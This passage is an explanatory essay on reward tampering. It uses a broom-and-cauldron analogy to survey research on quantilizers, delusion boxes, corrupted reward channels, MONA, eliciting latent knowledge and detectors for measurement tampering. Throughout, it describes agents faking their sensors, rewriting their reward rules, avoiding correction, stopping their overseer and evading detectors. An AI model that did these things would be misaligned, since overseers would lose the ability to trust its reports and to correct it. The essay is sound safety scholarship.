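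Mickey can also undo the guarantee by restarting the broom whenever it fails. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 plans fill the cauldron, and the sluice plan is one of them. The broom's best 1,000 plans include those 100, so most runs fail. If Mickey keeps restarting the broom until the cauldron is full, the chance that the sluice plan filled it is 1 in 100, ten times the risk he thought he had accepted.

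The cap applies to useful actions as well as harmful ones. If one person in a million would find the solution to a problem in quantum chemistry, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts. To find it reliably, the designer has to set $q$ near one in a million, and the harm may then rise a millionfold. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that nobody can locate such a breaking point in advance. In a comment exchange on Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposers of a scheme for risk-averse AIs also says that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

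### Aspirations instead of scores

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works with a group that drops the score altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an agent that tracks several quantities and tries to bring their expected totals into an acceptable region, the *aspiration set*. A shopper might aspire to ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Mickey might ask for at least a 0.95 probability of a full cauldron and at most a 0.01 probability of a flooded workshop.

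The agent first works out which totals it can reach from each state. It then picks any action. If that action would take the average outside the aspiration set, the agent mixes in other actions that bring the average back. In the simplest case, the aspiration is a single number, such as a 0.96 chance of a full cauldron. The broom might pick "pour two buckets", which gives 0.975. Stopping gives 0.9, so the broom pours two buckets with probability 0.8 and stops with probability 0.2, for an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.96. In a longer job, the broom passes a new aspiration to each later step. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any feasible aspiration if it knows the probabilities of all outcomes and the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state.

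An agent can meet its target on average and still produce extreme outcomes, as the maximiser that started up 60% of the time did. Heitzig's group gives the example of an agent told to restore the pre-industrial temperature that chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The group therefore uses the agent's freedom in how it meets the target to favour safer actions. One criterion, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising such a criterion, because that would bring back the extreme solutions they want to avoid. Instead, they let it influence a partly random choice.

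Simple criteria have worked poorly so far. In one of the group's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. With one measure of moderation, it picked six on each of the first two days. With another, it did nothing for four days and then had to pick six on each of the last two. The 2024 paper's numerical experiments test how much computation the method needs, not whether its agents behave safely. The group also leaves open how to stop an aspiration-based agent from getting another agent to maximise for it.

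### A test of a capped reward

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a related hope, that an agent gains little by gaming a reward with a fixed maximum. The learner in this experiment was an ordinary reward maximiser, so only the reward was limited. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned reward for relieving three internal "needs", which grew over time. If $D_t$ is the total level of need at step $t$, the relief over $T$ steps adds up to

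$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

This can never exceed the starting level, which was 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agent a button that reset all its needs to zero.

Adding the button cut the number of training runs that learned the task from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, and from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20 in a second grid world. The cap held, and on each of 200 layouts, a route that used the button once or twice and still reached the goal would have earned at least 1.46, about twice what the trained agents got. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random overall, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than an agent acting at random would. The small, easy reward seems to have kept the learner from discovering the larger one.

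A penalty for pressing the button changed this. In one setting, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too little. In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 per press.

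## Tampering with the sensor

Metoyer's agent could press a button that reset its own needs. A broom with the reading objective could take a similar shortcut by placing a picture of a full cauldron in front of its sensor.

The picture is only one of its options. Light from the cauldron enters the camera, the camera sends a reading, a memory stores it, and a scoring rule turns it into points. The broom can interfere anywhere along this chain:

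- It can change what the camera sees, for instance by holding up the picture.
- It can change the camera or the memory, by rewiring the lens to send "full" or by overwriting old readings.
- It can change the rule, so that "not full" also earns a point.

Designers easily overlook an agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that theoretical models usually give an agent a perfect record of its past, but a real agent's memory is part of its environment, and the environment can modify it.

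Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) sort these acts into two classes in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. *Input tampering* is faking the view, the camera or the stored readings, so that the unchanged rule receives false information. *Reward function tampering* is rewriting the rule or interfering with the people who maintain it. If Mickey corrects the rule every evening, a broom that hides from him then is also tampering with the reward function.

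Input tampering is hard to define because the sensor may still work. A camera with a picture in front of it correctly shows the picture, but its reading no longer depends on the cauldron. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the features of the world that matter for the task. They also allow a normal range of variation, because otherwise a broom would be tampering every time it turned around. A broom can also cheat without tampering if the rule gives a point for each "full" reading. It can look at a full cauldron a thousand times a minute, which exploits a bad rule but leaves the whole chain from cauldron to reading intact.

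### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues analyse the motive to tamper with *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else, and an arrow means that one thing can affect another. A diagram of the broom would contain three paths from its action to its score:

$$\text{action} \to \text{cauldron} \to \text{reading} \to \text{score}$$

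$$\text{action} \to \text{view} \to \text{reading} \to \text{score}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{rule} \to \text{score}$$

An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The view and the rule both lie on such paths, but Mickey wants the broom to use only the top path.

The diagram cannot show that tampering is the broom's best option. If a picture fools the camera only 90% of the time, the broom does better by pouring, even though the arrow through the view is still there. A *missing* path is more informative because it rules out the motive to tamper, however capable the agent becomes. The remedies discussed below therefore try to remove paths.

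The analysis's running example is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. In one version, the two numbers that make up the reward rule lie on floor tiles, and stepping on a tile flips its number between +1 and −1. The rule wrongly rewards rocks at first, but passing the user's tile corrects it. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything.

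In another version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. It scores highest by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Sharing a camera with the scoring rule may restrain the agent, because faking the view also blinds it, and it may need to see. If Mickey gave the scoring rule its own camera as a safeguard, he could accidentally remove this restraint, because the broom could cover that camera and keep a clear view of the river.

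### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the most general version of the picture. They put a box between the agent and the world, and the box runs any program the agent writes. If $o^e$ is what the world sends and $d$ is the agent's program, the agent observes

$$o = d(o^e)$$

At first $d$ changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would change it.

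A reward maximiser has the box send the highest possible reward at every step. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, such as a "full" reading, has the box produce the shortest pattern that meets the goal. An agent that scores by predicting its next observation has the box produce observations that are trivial to predict. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment leaves the box alone in the long run, because the box's output would teach it nothing about the world outside.

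For the reward maximiser, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let $P$ be that probability and $\bar r$ the average reward per step for honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box earns at least $P$. Honest work earns at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect score in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

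$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

A broom that gets a "full" reading 90.5% of the time without cheating will use the box once it is 91.3% sure the box exists. If it got that reading without cheating only half the time, it would need to be just 67% sure.

Ring and Orseau's next result suggests that a broom sitting behind its picture may not be harmless. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. Once the box supplies full reward at every step, the agent can lose points only if something alters its program. The best policy for a reward maximiser is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. They argue this for a simplified case and describe their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. But the reasoning carries over to a broom that earns a point for every "full" reading, day after day. Mickey is the person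 most likely to take its picture down, so the broom has a reason to stop him. A broom that earns a point for a single reading has no such reason after the camera has taken it.

### A bucket in the tomato garden

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments. In one, based on a suggestion by Toby Ord, a single square acts as a delusion box. An agent walks around a garden of tomato plants, which dry out from time to time, and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. While the agent stands on the square that holds a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

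The researchers ran two standard learning algorithms in the garden, and both learned to fake the view instead of watering. This was early evidence that ordinary training can produce tampering, but the tampering required very little of the agent. The bucket is an ordinary square, so a wandering agent will eventually step on it, and it gets the reward immediately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same garden for agents built on language models.

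### Learning from a faulty channel

One might hope to avoid all this by building an agent that wants the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when such an agent can succeed. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot r$, and the agent sees

$$\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$$

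where $C_s$ describes how the channel distorts rewards in that state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knows the facts. If every true reward function and every distortion is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

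The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A true reward of $r$ in one becomes $1 - r$ in the other, and the distortion changes so that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and over $t$ steps its true rewards $G$ in the two worlds add up to

$$G(\text{world}) + G(\text{mirror world}) = t$$

An agent that earns 80 points out of 100 in one world earns 20 in the other. The robot might decide that the shower's reward is too good to be true and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could be the false one, and the robot's data cannot show which reward is false.

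Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the theorem allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. Their next result is more discouraging. Even if the designers know that at most a few states are corrupt and that there are plenty of good ones, an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence can still do as badly as one that maximises it. With 25 risky states, both can lose up to 0.96 of the possible 1 point per step. This happens because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that a state's observed reward is too high.

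Richer data can solve this. In what Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback, an agent in one state also learns about the value of others. The robot can leave the shower and ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn all the true rewards provided that it can check each state from

- at least one state that is certain to be safe, or
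- more than $2q$ different states.

If one state is corrupt, three viewpoints are enough, because at least two must be right and they form a majority. Stories about what people value could provide enough viewpoints, as could careful human evaluations made back in a laboratory. Watching a person act may not, because it mostly reveals the value of nearby states.

The theorem depends on a correct value for $q$. In the earlier example, a power surge could jam two of the broom's cameras at once. If three cameras share that circuit, a designer who assumes that at most one can fail will trust a unanimous vote that may be wrong. The model also assumes that the distortion is fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions change the distortion, as they do when the agent builds a delusion box.

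They suggest a quantilizer for cases where cross-checking is impossible. They tested a simple one on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The quantilizer picked at random among the tiles whose reported reward was above a threshold. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

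| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, where it observed an average reward of about 0.92. The quantilizer did far better when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one, though its results varied a lot between runs.

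### Why an advanced agent might prefer the signal

Mickey gave the broom its reading objective by scoring the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent could reach the same objective by itself, even if its designers only ever rewarded it for real successes. Their argument has roughly these premises:

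1. The agent plans to get reward, and works out what produces reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts.
3. It can test that hypothesis cheaply, and recognises when a test is worth its cost.
4. With enough actions available, some way of controlling the signal exists.
5. An agent much more capable than people can win a contest with them over that control.

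Suppose Mickey sends the broom a 1 whenever the cauldron is full. The broom can explain its rewards in two ways: full cauldrons produce reward, or the arrival of a 1 is the reward. Both fit all the data. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second explanation. The broom can refute the first, though, by feeding a 1 into the channel while the cauldron is empty. If only full cauldrons produced reward, it would get nothing, but it gets a 1.

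The test can be worthwhile even if the broom thinks the signal is very unlikely to be what counts. Suppose honest work earns the broom 0.905 points per look, it expects 1,000 more looks, and the test wastes one of them if the cauldron is what counts. If the signal is what counts, faking it adds 0.095 points per look, or 95 in all. If the broom gives this a 1% chance, the test has an expected gain of 0.95 points and an expected loss of about 0.90.

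The argument depends heavily on the first premise. This agent tries to predict and maximise the signal. An agent that treated the signal as evidence about something else could take the same test as proof that the channel is faulty and go back to filling cauldrons. The second premise could also fail if designers found a way to build in the right bias, and the third could fail if somebody were watching and punished the experiment.

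Premise 4 excludes narrow systems. A chess program that can only name moves cannot reach its own scoring code unless that code has a bug that moves can trigger. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, accepts that the argument fails when a system's actions are restricted, but notes that internet access would allow many complex actions. For the last premise, it compares people trying to keep control of the reward to people trying to beat AlphaGo at Go.

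In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This conclusion goes well beyond the example of the broom with a picture. It depends on the agent continuing to protect its signal after gaining control of it, because there is always some small chance that somebody will take it back. This is the same argument as the one about the broom that never stops, with a "full" reading in place of a full cauldron, and it needs the same premises.

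### Does training on reward create a wish for it?

Turner disputes that trained systems would want their reward. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward.

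His reason is the way the reward enters training. In the simplest method, called REINFORCE, the program tries an action and then adjusts the numbers $\theta$ in its network:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. When the reward is positive, the update makes the action more likely next time. The reward only determines how strong the adjustment is, and the network need not represent it.

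If a broom learned in a workshop without pictures, its training would have strengthened pouring thousands of times but never picture-hanging. Even with pictures available, a broom with a one-in-a-million chance of hanging one on each attempt would have only about a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 attempts. After training, the broom might have a habit of pouring, or something like a wish for full cauldrons, and ignore a picture it came across later.

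The tomato garden makes this less reassuring. When an agent can easily stumble on a shortcut, the same kind of update strengthens its tendency to take it. An agent that always heads for the bucket in the garden chooses reward over the task there, but this does not show that it would look for a bucket elsewhere.

Critics replied that Turner's claim is too broad because some agents plan by searching for actions that score well under a model of the reward, and these agents are built to target reward. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which train a network directly without this search. The essay casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce the planning agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, but it does not refute their argument about how such an agent would behave.

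Other replies separate the training process from the network it produces. Training searches for networks that get high reward, whether or not those networks aim at reward. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between a success metric, which shapes behaviour through feedback, and a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. Once training has ended, only the target states guide what the agent does. In an agent that keeps learning while it works, as people do, both operate at once, and a shortcut it finds can still become a habit. Some critics go further and claim that current language models do pursue reward, which is a question about how deployed systems behave.

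### Cutting off later reward

If reward strengthens whatever came before it, designers can change how far back its influence reaches. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried this in a small grid world where an agent earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in others.

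Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that comes after it. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but the extra boxes that follow make the move look valuable, so the agent learns it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on a different quantity:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

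The approval is an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks for the future. An overseer who sees no good reason to park a box in front of the camera gives the move no credit, and the move earns no credit from later boxes either. The agent learned to block the camera with ordinary training but not with MONA, which did not require the overseer to recognise the trick.

The method's limits follow from its formula. It does not protect against tampering that is rewarded immediately, because the formula still includes $r_t$. The bucket in the tomato garden, for example, brings reward in the same step. If the overseer approves of a harmful move, perhaps because it looks like tidying up, the agent will learn to make it. The agent also cannot learn a brilliant plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

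An earlier design applies a similar idea to whole episodes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time the agent can affect the outside world, the episode's reward is already settled, so it gains nothing by seizing power there. But the operator who types in the rewards is inside the room, and a persuasive agent might still gain by misleading him. The algorithm is also theoretical, and nobody could run it.

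### Judging the future by the present rule

MONA changes what training strengthens. Another approach changes what a planning agent maximises, so that a new rule is worth nothing to it. Dewey's observation-utility agent works this way. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2007 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. Let $\Theta_t$ be the rule in force at time $t$, and let the agent be planning at time $k$. The change is a single subscript:

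$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

A broom that scores outcomes by whatever rule is installed at the time gains by installing a rule that gives a point for everything. It has no such incentive if it scores every predicted outcome by its current rule, because an empty cauldron still earns nothing under that rule.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend such principles in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* because these spare people from having to guess which agents are safe. But this one leaves open how the broom should plan for Mickey's corrections. If the broom foresees that it will act on the new rule after a correction, it has a reason to protect today's rule, mistakes included, because the change is a loss by that rule. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, this kind of agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.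 An agent that instead plans as if it would always follow today's rule, although it will not, has no reason to seek or avoid corrections. In the same grid, it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

The proof for the second agent assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the rule, the agent might have an incentive to change it, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

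Judging by the present rule doesn't solve the problem of the picture, because a rule that gives a point for a "full" reading also gives it to a forecast that includes the picture. The broom also needs a rule that scores its full record or its belief about the cauldron, as in Hibbard's proposal. Everitt and colleagues point out that scoring a belief can go wrong, because the belief is stored as numbers that the rule has to read correctly. If (0.9, 0.1) means "probably full" this week and retraining reverses the order of the entries, the same rule will reward an empty cauldron. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model, but says that agents with bad models will run into simpler problems first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

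### Feedback that the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores future corrections when it plans cannot prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that learn the rule from people but cannot influence what they will learn. The expected result of the learning must be the same whatever the agent does.

One way to address this tampering is to have the broom work out what rule Mickey *would have* given it if it had gone to him and stood still, and then maximise that. In an earlier example, the broom slipped Mickey a potion that made him approve of everything. Here the broom would gain nothing by doing so, because the potion cannot change what Mickey would have said without it.

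Alternatively, the broom can treat Mickey's wishes as an unknown fact and everything he says as evidence about it. This removes the motive to change the rule, since the broom cannot change the fact. But the broom must assume how Mickey's words relate to his wishes, and data cannot correct a wrong assumption because the broom never observes his wishes directly. If it takes drugged approval for sincere approval, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what he wants.

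Both designs leave the broom with a motive to obtain *more* information. Mickey usually wants this, but Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. Both designs can also lead the broom to ignore a genuine correction. If Mickey changes his mind because of something the broom did, the broom still follows the hypothetical Mickey, who never changed his.

### A broom that no longer cheats

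Suppose the remedies succeed completely. The broom judges plans by a sound rule, bases its score on an undistorted belief about the cauldron, and cannot steer what Mickey teaches it. It now gains nothing by hanging up the picture. In the diagram, the designers have closed the paths through the view and the rule. They have left open the path from the action through the cauldron to the score because the broom needs it to do its job, but the broom also floods the workshop through this path.

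Preventing tampering may even lead the broom to use more water, because a broom that could cheat needed only one picture to fool its sensor, while an honest broom uses every bucket it can. If the honest broom is also unsure what Mickey means by "full", it has a reason to keep asking him as long as an answer might change what it does. Everitt and colleagues set aside side effects and the choice of a good reward function as separate problems.

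Penalizing effort does not prevent tampering either. With a penalty of 0.001 per action, a broom that does not tamper stops after six buckets. A broom whose objective is the sensor reading, under the same penalty, hangs up the picture because that takes only one action.

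## Telling real success from apparent success

Suppose Mickey sits in another room and has to judge from the camera's reports on a screen whether the cauldron is full. He is in a worse position than the broom, which remembers whether it hung up a picture. Like a broom that had erased this memory, he would mistake a faked "full" for an ordinary reading.

### More cameras

Mickey might install more cameras. If each of three cameras wrongly reports "full" for 5% of unfilled cauldrons, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about one is 0.05³, or 0.000125. Three "full" readings would then raise the odds that the cauldron is full from 9:1 to 72,000:1.

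That figure holds only if nobody chooses plans for their effect on the cameras. A broom that searches for ways to make all three report "full" may decide to hang three pictures, and the three errors then have a single cause. Let $t$ be the fraction of unfilled cauldrons for which the broom has carried out such a plan. The chance that an unfilled cauldron produces three "full" readings is now

$$t + (1-t) \times 0.05^3$$

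If $t$ is only 0.01, this comes to about 0.0101, and Mickey's doubt after three "full" readings is 1 in 890 instead of 1 in 72,000. A fourth camera barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term. If the broom always finds such a plan, the readings leave Mickey's doubt at 1 in 10. $t$ grows as the broom gets better at searching, whereas a camera's chance of sticking doesn't depend on the broom.

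Extra cameras can still make cheating score lower than filling the cauldron. Suppose the broom earns its point only if every camera reports "full", each action subtracts 0.001 from its score, and covering a lens takes one action. Pouring six buckets scores about 0.9924. Covering seven lenses scores 0.993 and covering eight scores 0.992, so the broom scores higher by filling the cauldron if there are eight cameras. The extra cameras stop helping once the broom discovers that a single cable carries all eight signals, because it can tamper with the cable instead of covering each lens.

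Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, recommend independent sensors but would rather get the information from the AI than rely on them. They worry that sensors may fail against a system whose plans are too sophisticated for people to follow, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect something from one's own AI. Sending a person to look may not help either, because a capable enough system could incapacitate that person and write the report itself.

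### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI contains a *predictor*, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to a video they like. Those actions may keep a thief out, but they may also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

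If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, its internal calculations probably represent the theft in some form. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting at such information, which is "latent" in that it is hidden from the people who ask. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter* that would use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

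Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and translates it into an answer.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a plan would fool people, which is when the owner most needs a reliable reporter. If some of the training answers are wrong, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, just as the camera rule fitted the 1,000 labelled cauldrons better than the correct rule did. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside and ask how training could favour the direct translator even if every answer were right.

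### Two proposals and how they could fail

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" studies this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method produces the wrong reporter. One plausible failure, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a method, because the goal is a method that works however capable the AI becomes.

The builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9 and steals the diamond. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training penalizes it.

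The breaker can answer with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter detects any trick that the human operator could have planned, at least if the predictor detects it too. But the AI might later corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human understands. Even the most thorough human observer would miss this, so the reporter would say that the diamond is safe.

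The builder could instead penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to include a whole model of how people understand the scene, while a direct translator only has to map between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If that mapping is simpler than the model, the penalty favours the direct translator.

However, the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as individual atoms, the entry for "diamond" has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. A larger and stranger predictor may need longer entries, but the human simulator stays the same size because human understanding doesn't change with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

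Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, since a direct translator could reuse work the predictor had already done. They found a possible failure here too, but could not rule out that a clever choice of training cases would prevent it. They also thought it plausible that an ordinary reporter would learn to translate. Their counterexamples therefore show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but not that they would fail in practice.

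### What feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An honest agent that knows about the jam estimates the wind from the temperature and rainfall, but an agent answers "no wind" if it has learned to copy an evaluator who still trusts the gauge.

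One theorem shows that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that does as well as possible on that feedback copies the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the training may still produce an agent that copies the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations.

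The last result is the impossibility in the title, and it is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, but not how likely they are to get a dishonest one. It also applies only to training methods that do not favour one agent over another when both perform equally well. A method that examines an agent's internal calculations, or penalises its complexity, could favour one. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their result holds even without the dictionary problem.

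### Looking for fake successes inside a model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests methods that use a model's internal calculations. It introduces four datasets in which several yes-or-no measurements are meant to show whether an outcome occurred.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program leaves a diamond object in a list | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the list | Four methods beat the simple ones |
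| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | The best method beats the simple ones but is far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | The best method beats the simple ones but stays well below the ceiling |
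| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of several tests | No method clearly beats the simple ones |

In one fake success in the vault example, some code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code has already changed the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, with easy cases whose measurements always match the outcome, and an *untrusted* part, where they may not. The methods have access to the measurements for both parts but not to the true outcomes of the untrusted cases. In the vault's untrusted training data, 40% of cases are real successes and 10% are fakes, so a case with three positive measurements is fake one time in five.

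The methods start with a language model, usually one trained to predict the measurements. The simple methods use the model's predictions directly, in the hope that real successes score higher than fakes. The most successful of the others uses disagreement between measurements. If the broom covers two of three lenses and the third camera reports "not full", Mickey can tell that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise such cases from the model's internal activity. They then apply it to cases where all the measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model.

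Another method trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, assuming that fake successes will look stranger than real ones. A third removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive and trains a probe on what remains. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model but leaves out its overall verdict on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive.

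The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real success above a random fake, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the vault data, the probe for disagreement scored 0.93, the probe for strangeness 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the best methods come close to a detector trained on the true outcomes. They suspect that two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, are unrealistic because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in them.

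A detector in use also needs a cut-off. Roger and colleagues estimated one on the vault data that was meant to let 5% of fakes through, and with the best probe it let through 3.8%. But the fakes were fixed in advance, and nobody was trying to evade the detector. When a detector helps to choose plans, the broom can learn to fool it, as it can other sensors. If the broom could try 100 different fakes and see which ones passed, and each had an independent 3.8% chance of passing, at least one would pass 98% of the time.

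Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related idea on other datasets, so their scores don't replace the 2023 scores. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name such as Bob. The detectors learned normal activity from easy, correctly answered questions, then had to flag uses of the faulty rule on hard ones.

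The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also used the unlabelled test cases, which would not be available to a detector that must catch the first failure. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. An earlier version of the datasets had used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names and tested the detectors on new ones, the scores on most tasks fell or did not improve, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the name. The models were small and used simple rules of thumb, so these results are weak evidence of how well detectors would work against deliberate deception.

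### When the sensor is a person

A person who judges an AI's work is also a sensor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, and the training process infers a reward from their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if these people see only part of each attempt and fill in the rest from their beliefs.

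Let $J$ be the average true value of an agent's work and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it appears to the evaluator. Some attempts look better than they are and others look worse. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Training on the evaluator's choices maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the resulting agent can go wrong, compared with an agent that does the best possible work:

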